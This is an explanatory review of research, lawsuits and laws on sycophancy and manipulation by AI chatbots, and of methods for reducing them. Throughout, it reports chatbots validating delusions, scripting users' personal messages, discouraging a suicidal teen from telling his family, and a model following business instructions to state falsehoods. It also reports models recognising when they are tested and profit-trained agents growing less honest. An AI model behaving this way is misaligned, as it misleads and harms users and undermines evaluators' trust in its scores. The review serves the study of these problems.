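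Claude most often put people's beliefs at risk through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright invention. In one group of conversations, users came to believe that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, Claude wrote people's romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Some people who sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives regretted it immediately, typically with remarks like "it wasn't me".

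Claude seldom had to push users, because they asked whether they were wrong or what they should say, and Claude did as they asked. Most of this behavior is better described as sycophancy or excessive deference than as manipulation. A human coach who decided what a client should say in every text message would also be doing the job badly, even if the client kept asking.

The rates are rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first filter also dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers think their counts of actual distortion are probably too low, because they saw each conversation separately and would have missed anyone who later regretted Claude's advice but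 never told it.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where there were signs that people had adopted false beliefs. It was below average where people seemed to have acted against their values, but this is almost true by definition, because the main sign of such actions was expressed regret.

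This is some of the best evidence from real use that a developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings would reward the wrong behaviour. But people who leave ratings may be unusual, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over people's judgement. Selecting the answers the reward model scored highest did not much change how often Claude did so. That is better than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it means the reward model did little to correct the problem.

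Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the increase was gradual, and users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models may have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so that emotional conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Anthropic says that sycophancy itself has declined with each generation of its models.

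Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of sampled conversations about personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Because relationships are a common subject, they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of the others. This pattern is a problem for an AI coach, because it is most likely to approve a bad plan when the client argues hard for it.

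In all these studies, the company chose the questions and used one of its own models to do the rating. Anthropic has since let three outside groups design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, without seeing the conversations. The groups may publish findings that embarrass the company. Anthropic (2026) describes early results from a team at Oxford, which found that people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. Either side could be responding to the other, since a cheerful user may also draw a warmer reply.

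### Relying on a chatbot because other care is scarce

Researchers can seldom tell from logs why someone turned to a chatbot. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who used general chatbots at least weekly for their mental or emotional health. Eight also kept diaries for four weeks. Most participants had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones, often without noticing.

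Several users had lost their insurance, faced months-long waiting lists or could not afford therapy. One could not pay $200, or even the reduced rate that an online therapy service offered. Others had friends but did not want to tire them with complaints. For most, the chatbot filled gaps between other kinds of support, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable.

These people knew about the risks. They called the flattery "glazing", and many had written instructions telling their chatbot not to do it. One participant, who wished that the chatbot "would fight with me a little bit more", had told it to stop asking questions and end the conversation, but it still replied. People kept using chatbots because they didn't want to lose support that was immediate, cheap and free of judgement. One participant said that a chatbot's constant questions had made her "spiral worse" until she resolved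 the issue with a human therapist.

Vecchione and colleagues argue that users accept an unfair bargain, because the products are designed for engagement and the alternatives are out of reach. Their interviews support the claim about alternatives better than the claim about design, since participants believed that companies wanted to keep them talking but had no special knowledge of the companies' decisions. The study interviewed eighteen people who already relied on chatbots, so it cannot show how common such reliance is or whether it leaves people worse off. It does weaken the argument that dissatisfied customers will force companies to improve, since someone with nowhere else to go may keep using a product that she knows flatters her.

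In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that some Claude users also said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22% of those seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, though others may have had one without mentioning it.

### Lawsuits over self-harm and delusions

By November 2025, *The New York Times* had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says that most involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users for over a year, so it would probably account for most of the cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

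In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, a procedural step that does not decide their merits. The lawsuits concern users who killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns, and at least one who killed another person. According to Futurism, the plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o was a dangerous product whose harms OpenAI could have foreseen, and that the company put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI has called the cases heartbreaking and says it continues to train ChatGPT to recognise distress.

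The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died on 11 April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so withdrawing it sooner could not have saved him. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. It has since introduced summaries that help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge only over time. OpenAI says that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

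Transcripts show what a chatbot told someone, and some of what it told these users was plainly wrong. But people often turn to a chatbot when they are already in despair, so the transcripts cannot establish what would have happened without it. Estrella's belief that GPT-4o saved his life is uncertain for the same reason. A court may still find a company liable without scientific certainty about the cause, since civil cases depend on what is more likely than not and on whether the company took reasonable care.

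In the leading case against a companion app, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of the app's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so her case ended without a verdict on whether the app caused his death.

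### Laws and official inquiries

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

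California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a similar crisis procedure. Operators must also disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. For users known to be minors, operators must remind them every three hours to take a break and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards used to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision.

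Neither law limits flattery, and the notices may do little against it, since knowing that the adviser was an AI did not protect people in the experiments on quarrels. The crisis procedures address only the rarest and most serious cases, and would not have stopped the April 2025 update from praising a bad business plan. California also exempts chatbots used only for customer service or a business's operations, so its law probably doesn't cover an AI manager.

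The European Union's AI Act addresses manipulation more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also forbids employers to use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This limits how closely an AI manager could tailor its praise or pressure to a worker's mood.

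The ban on manipulation would clearly apply to an AI companion designed to exploit lonely people until they spent their savings. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that learned from ratings to flatter. The text applies to techniques that aim to distort behaviour or have that effect, but the phrase "purposefully manipulative" fits poorly if no one chose the technique. The requirement of significant harm would also exclude most bad advice about a quarrel or a career.

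In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm, especially to children. The orders are part of a study and do not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. The answers could reveal whether companies other than OpenAI choose between versions of a chatbot by how often people come back. So far, outsiders know about this practice mainly at OpenAI.

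## Methods for reducing sycophancy and manipulation, and how well they work

Few laws cover ordinary flattery, so reducing it is mostly up to the companies that build models or turn them into products. They can change how they train a model, adjust its internal activity while it runs, or give it different instructions. In several current models, a well-written instruction cuts sycophancy by about half or more, which is more than most published training methods have achieved. But an instruction that stresses only accuracy also makes models respond more coldly to people who are upset. Researchers have tested hardly any of these methods against manipulation.

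### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

A model that answers a neutral question correctly may give way once the user states a view. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used the model's own neutral answers to correct this. The model first answers a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two options. The researchers then add a sentence in which the user says they like the wrong option, and train the model to give its original answer anyway. If $p$ is the plain question, $p'$ the version with the user's opinion and $y$ the model's answer to $p$, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

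$$-\log \pi(y \mid p')$$

Nobody has to write the correct replies, and they never come from an older, weaker model.

A second version works on the model's internal activity, its numerical representation of the text. If $h(p')$ is this activity when the model reads the altered question and $h_0(p)$ the activity when the untrained model reads the plain one, training reduces the average of

$$\lVert h(p') - h_0(p) \rVert^2$$

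over the stretch of text that the two versions share at the end.

The researchers trained the models on science and reasoning questions and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In every question, the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models avoided sycophancy.

| Model | Before training | Trained to match its answers | Trained to match its internal activity |
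|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The four Gemma models improved by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini, the strongest of the five, had less room to improve and gained about 3 points at best. Its accuracy on questions without a user's opinion fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with the first method and 87.8% with the second. Training Gemini on correct replies written by an older model reduced its accuracy to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic.

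Consistency training needs a version of the question without the bias, which is hard to write when the user is describing a quarrel rather than asking an exam question. A developer could delete "I think I was right" from a woman's account of a row with her sister, but the rest would still be told from her side. Retelling the story from the sister's side and training the model to reach the same verdict might work better, though Irpan and colleagues did not try anything like this. They warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of what users tell it. That would be a serious fault in a coach, who must consider what the client wants even when the client is wrong about the facts.

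The method suits performance reviews well. When a manager asks for a review and mentions that the employee is difficult, a developer can remove that remark and leave the attendance and sales records unchanged.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Another approach keeps human feedback but delays it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers choosing among three products whose details only the chatbot could see. In the ordinary version, a simulated shopper compared pieces of advice as soon as the conversation ended. In the hindsight version, the shopper first made a decision and learned from a language model whether the product met their needs, then judged the advice. Raising false hopes can earn a chatbot a good immediate rating, but it helps much less if the shopper has already found out, for example, that the television lacks 8K resolution.

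The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with a version of Llama-3-8B trained in one of these two ways.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

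A decision scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the person bought nothing. A suitable product scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. A company that looked only at the first row would think the two chatbots were equally good, although one had led most of its customers to make purchases they regretted.

Training the model not to oversell televisions did much less to reduce its sycophancy in general, and evidently did not teach it to disagree with people about other things. On a separate benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the model trained with hindsight 0.667.

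Coaching would also be harder to simulate than shopping. To judge advice about the café, the simulator would have to predict its takings, and it might overestimate them. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot cannot influence the simulator's mistakes, so training does not reward it for distorting them. But if the simulator consistently predicted that cafés would succeed, training would still reward the coach for telling people to open them.

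A coaching company could avoid simulation by asking real clients for ratings three months later. It would probably be tempted to combine these with the immediate ratings, which are more plentiful. The formula for training on approval suggests that a small dose of delayed feedback would achieve little. Suppose the flattering reply leads by 0.3 in immediate ratings and trails by 0.3 in delayed ones, the model starts out flattering half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With $w$ as the weight on delayed ratings, flattery's lead is

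$$0.3(1-w) - 0.3w = 0.3 - 0.6w$$

| Weight on delayed ratings | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 18% |
| 1 | 5% |

These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to limits on engagement targets. A company that adds a well-being score to its existing target for daily return visits may change its chatbot much less than its announcement suggests. It also has to use the well-being score when choosing which finished version to release, since OpenAI's staff reported that return visits had counted in favour of the April 2025 update. No trial described here has compared otherwise identical products with and without engagement targets. The closest thing to evidence is that Flourish, the only companion app in the farewell audit run as a public benefit corporation, never tried to stop users leaving. One app is too few to show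 that its legal form or its targets made the difference.

### Warm replies to disagreeable users

Training models on warm replies made them less accurate and more sycophantic in the experiment published in *Nature*. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) asked whether a related harm, greater willingness to help with dangerous requests, comes from warmth itself or from the conversations used to teach it. If the warm training replies nearly always go along with the user, a model may learn compliance along with warmth.

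The researchers took ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online and had GPT-4o rewrite them so that the users were blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure, while the replies were warm and calming. They trained four small models on about 3,000 of these conversations. For comparison, they trained the same models on conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten only the replies, to make them warm, or only the users' messages.

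Ordinary warmth training made two of the four models easier to persuade to comply with harmful requests. Warmth training with disagreeable users and calming replies made all four models safer and still made them warmer. Rewriting only the users' messages also made the models safer but not warmer, so the calming replies seem necessary to achieve both.

The contrast was larger in a test with existing dialogue datasets. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 94% of harmful requests before training, 90% after training on a standard set of empathetic conversations, and 51% after training on conversations with disagreeable users. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 40%, 75% and 36%.

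This is good evidence that warmth training need not make a model more compliant, but only indirect evidence about sycophancy, which Cheung and Yang did not measure. A model can refuse to explain a crime and still tell someone he was right to stop speaking to his sister. One of the study's two tests also looked only for the usual signs of refusal and counted any reply without them as harmful. In the study's example of a warm refusal, the retrained model is asked how to torture someone and replies that it is not quite sure what the user means but would be happy to help if they explained. A coach who disagreed this way would leave the client unsure whether the coach had disagreed at all.

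*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* tested a more direct remedy, teaching the model a different tone for each kind of task. Its 4,803 training examples were direct for maths and law, professional for medicine and safety, warm for emotional support, and firm where users pressed a mistaken or doubtful opinion. On a test of whether models side with the user's stated views, Llama-3.1-8B's share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%. This was the paper's largest gain from this kind of training, but the model still sided with users more than 90% of the time. Its success rate at writing code also fell, from 43% to 32%.

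Removing flattery from the training data may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models becoming more agreeable after training on pairs of better and worse answers that looked neutral, so searching the data for compliments would find little to remove.

### Steering a model from the inside

If a trait such as sycophancy corresponds to a consistent pattern in a model's internal activity, developers can look for the pattern directly. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a way of doing this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From that description, a language model writes some instructions that bring the trait out and others that suppress it. The model under study answers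 the same questions under both sets of instructions. The researchers average its internal activity for each set and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{sycophantic}} - \bar{h}_{\text{not sycophantic}}$$

The result, $v$, is the persona vector. Developers can make the model less sycophantic by subtracting a multiple of $v$ from the model's activity, as Kirk and colleagues did when steering with the vector they had trained.

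Developers can also use the vector to monitor a model, measuring how far its activity lies along $v$ during a conversation and raising an alarm if it drifts. To screen training data, they take the same measurement for each example and for the model's own natural reply to the same prompt. An example that lies much further along $v$ than the natural reply is likely to make the model more sycophantic, even if no single sentence in it looks like flattery. Developers can also add the vector during training and remove it afterwards. The added vector already supplies the trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it from the data.

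How well steering works depends on what the vector captures. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* cites research showing that models represent agreement and flattery along separate directions. Steering against one could therefore leave the other unchanged. An AI coach could stop calling the client's café plan brilliant but still accept the client's sums when they are wrong.

The contrast used to find the vector matters just as much. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a model rewrite replies to be "less sycophantic", which the instructions defined as more dismissive, less helpful and more critical of the user. A vector from that contrast would probably make an AI coach ruder, but not necessarily more honest. A better contrast would be between two kind replies, one that agrees with the user and one that doesn't.

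Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity. A start-up that builds its AI coach on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic normally doesn't have this access, so it has to rely on the developer or on instructions to the model.

### Written principles

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to be sycophantic and not to encourage engagement or reliance that does not serve a person's real interests. It permits influence through evidence, sound arguments and accurate appeals to emotion, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec says that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter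 them, and that its factual answers should not depend on how a question is phrased.

These rules capture fairly well the distinctions that matter in relational work. The question about disclosure would identify a coach with a hidden aim, and the ban on exploiting weaknesses would cover a companion that openly begs a lonely user to stay.

A document changes a model only if developers use it in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that the later stages of training aimed at the values in the constitution. In Constitutional AI, an established method, a model criticises and revises answers using written principles, and AI judgements replace human preferences. This removes human raters who like being agreed with. But the AI judge applies whatever principles it is given, and in experiments by Bhattacharjee and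 colleagues, a small model became more sycophantic when the marking instructions called for supportiveness.

The published results also show that a model can fall short of its principles. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a business's instructions to say things it knows are false, if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. For example, a coaching company might tell it to assure clients that nearly everyone who finishes the programme gets promoted. The model could see this as harmless encouragement, but a client might pay for another six months because of it.

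### Instructions to challenge the user

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to disagree. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) includes one such instruction, asking the model to be "direct and respectful, not combative" and to skip unnecessary praise. Users can also rephrase their statements as questions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which this reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did. "Will six months' savings be enough to open a café?" should get a franker answer than "I'm sure six months' savings will be enough." A coaching app could make that change automatically before passing the message to the model.

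Instructions barely reduce sycophancy in older, smaller models. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* tested eight sets of instructions, one of which explicitly warned against sycophancy. Under the best set, GPT-4o-mini still gave sycophantic answers 89% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B did so 77% of the time.

Recent models respond much more. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in 500 conversations, each with five messages from a simulated user and five replies. The user might insist on a claim, mention their experience or push for a particular answer. Another model scored each conversation for sycophancy and poor acknowledgement. Sycophancy included abandoning a sound position under pressure or giving excessive praise. Poor acknowledgement meant ignoring what the user had said about their feelings, distorting it, or overriding their choices. A model could hold to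 the facts and still fail on acknowledgement by lecturing someone who had just described being humiliated.

The researchers compared a baseline instruction with one that put accuracy first. For four of the models, they also wrote a balanced instruction that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table gives failure rates for two of those four.

| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor acknowledgement | GPT-6-Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6-Astra: poor acknowledgement |
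|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy instruction clearly reduced sycophancy in all eight models. Poor acknowledgement also became more common in all eight, though the increase was statistically significant in only five. For Claude Fable 5.1, it rose from 1.8% to 12.8%. Comparing the rates alone understates this drawback, because nearly all of the remaining sycophancy was mild, while about half of the cases of poor acknowledgement were severe.

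The balanced instruction avoided most of this drawback and reduced sycophancy from 55.1% to 28.2% in GLM 5.3 and from 42.3% to 18.7% in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But the researchers had adjusted its wording by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Some simpler attempts failed. In a smaller test with four models, an accuracy instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of them worse at acknowledging people.

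### Overcorrection

Reducing sycophancy can go too far and make a model cold, or make it contradict people who are right. The second problem did not occur in these conversations. Under both the baseline and the accuracy instruction, the models always revised their positions when simulated users presented good new evidence. This is reassuring, but it is easier to recognise a verified message from a colleague as evidence than to recognise that a client knows her own marriage best.

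Coldness is the better-documented problem. Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate of the eight models under the baseline instruction (26.2%), but it failed to acknowledge users properly in 26.4% of the conversations that tested this, while no other model exceeded 5.5%. In a related finding, Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as markedly improved since Sonnet 4.6, except for "wet blanket" responses.

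If a more candid AI is also colder, some of the benefit of candour could be lost, because clients who feel dismissed may stop mentioning problems and patients may stop using the service. Trials of coaching and therapy have not established how much an AI's warmth contributes to results, so nobody can yet say how much sycophancy would be worth tolerating to keep that warmth.

### Failure in long conversations

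In Pulipaka and colleagues' study, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply. In the most common failure, the model gave up a sound position because the user insisted. This happened in 33% of the sycophancy conversations under the baseline instruction and 5% under the accuracy instruction. Most tests of consistency training and the other training methods described here used a single question and answer, so they would miss this kind of failure.

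Five replies are also very few compared with months of coaching. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and an instruction given at the start might also have less effect by the fiftieth message. Pulipaka and colleagues say that a low failure rate on their test does not show how a model behaves in a relationship that spans many sessions. A coaching company could check whether replies get worse over time by replaying old conversations with a new model and scoring the later replies separately.

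The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so the failure rates don't measure how often people encounter it in ordinary use. When they had two candidate scenarios, they kept the one DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed, which makes the test harder for every model and probably unfair to DeepSeek. Anthropic's study of real requests for personal guidance found sycophancy in 9% of conversations, but it covered different models and defined sycophancy differently.

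### Developers' reports on their own models

The test results that developers publish with each new model are the main source of information about manipulation, but they are hard to interpret. For the system card on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether a version without safeguards could run campaigns to influence people. That version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy for its models and the targets were simulated people. The test also measures what a model can do on request, while patients with an AI carer need to know whether it would manipulate them without being asked to.

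Models increasingly recognise tests, which is a problem for every behavioural score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from the report's automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises the report for giving little or no indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model flatters less when it suspects a test, its score will understate how much it flatters clients. It might instead flatter more, and the published figures do not show whether either happens.

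Studies of real conversations avoid this problem because users are not testing anything. These studies are a useful check on benchmark scores, but the companies that hold the logs decide who can study them.

### Remedies in a coaching, caring, managing or bargaining role

None of these tests gives the model a job serving the same person or organization over time. The shopping experiment comes closest, because the chatbot advises people on decisions with consequences, but each customer appears only once and wants something easy to check. *FIGS* includes scenarios about careers and families, and failures were most common in those about family and friends. However, the model is always a general assistant, with no client whose progress it must follow and no employer with interests of its own.

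The missing role matters because the right behaviour depends on it. If the woman with dementia asks every evening when her husband will be home, an AI carer instructed to put accuracy first could tell her each time that he is dead. The balanced instruction might work better because it includes responding to what she has shared, so the carer could ask what her husband is like. But that reply might score as evasive under a rule that requires a clear statement of the facts.

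An AI manager poses a different problem because the worker who messages it is not the party it acts for. Training against flattery might stop the manager from exaggerating a warehouse worker's dedication to get him to work at the weekend. It would not stop a manager from underpaying people without praising them, as the rule-based AI did in the Minecraft experiment. Fixing that would require comparing the ratings and pay with what a fair human manager would have given.

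Some of the remedies could do harm in bargaining. *FIGS* counts it as a failure if a model abandons a supported position because the user insists, and a purchasing agent trained to avoid this would be harder to talk into overpaying. But negotiators often lower a price without hearing any new evidence, simply to close a deal. An agent that treated every concession as sycophancy might lose deals that both sides wanted.

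Training on outcomes looks more promising for negotiators, because the price is known as soon as the deal is done. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise profit, the agents gave way less easily but also became less honest. A company using this method would have to score honesty towards the other side as well as price. The supplier may be best placed to help with that, because she knows what the agent told her and whether it was true.
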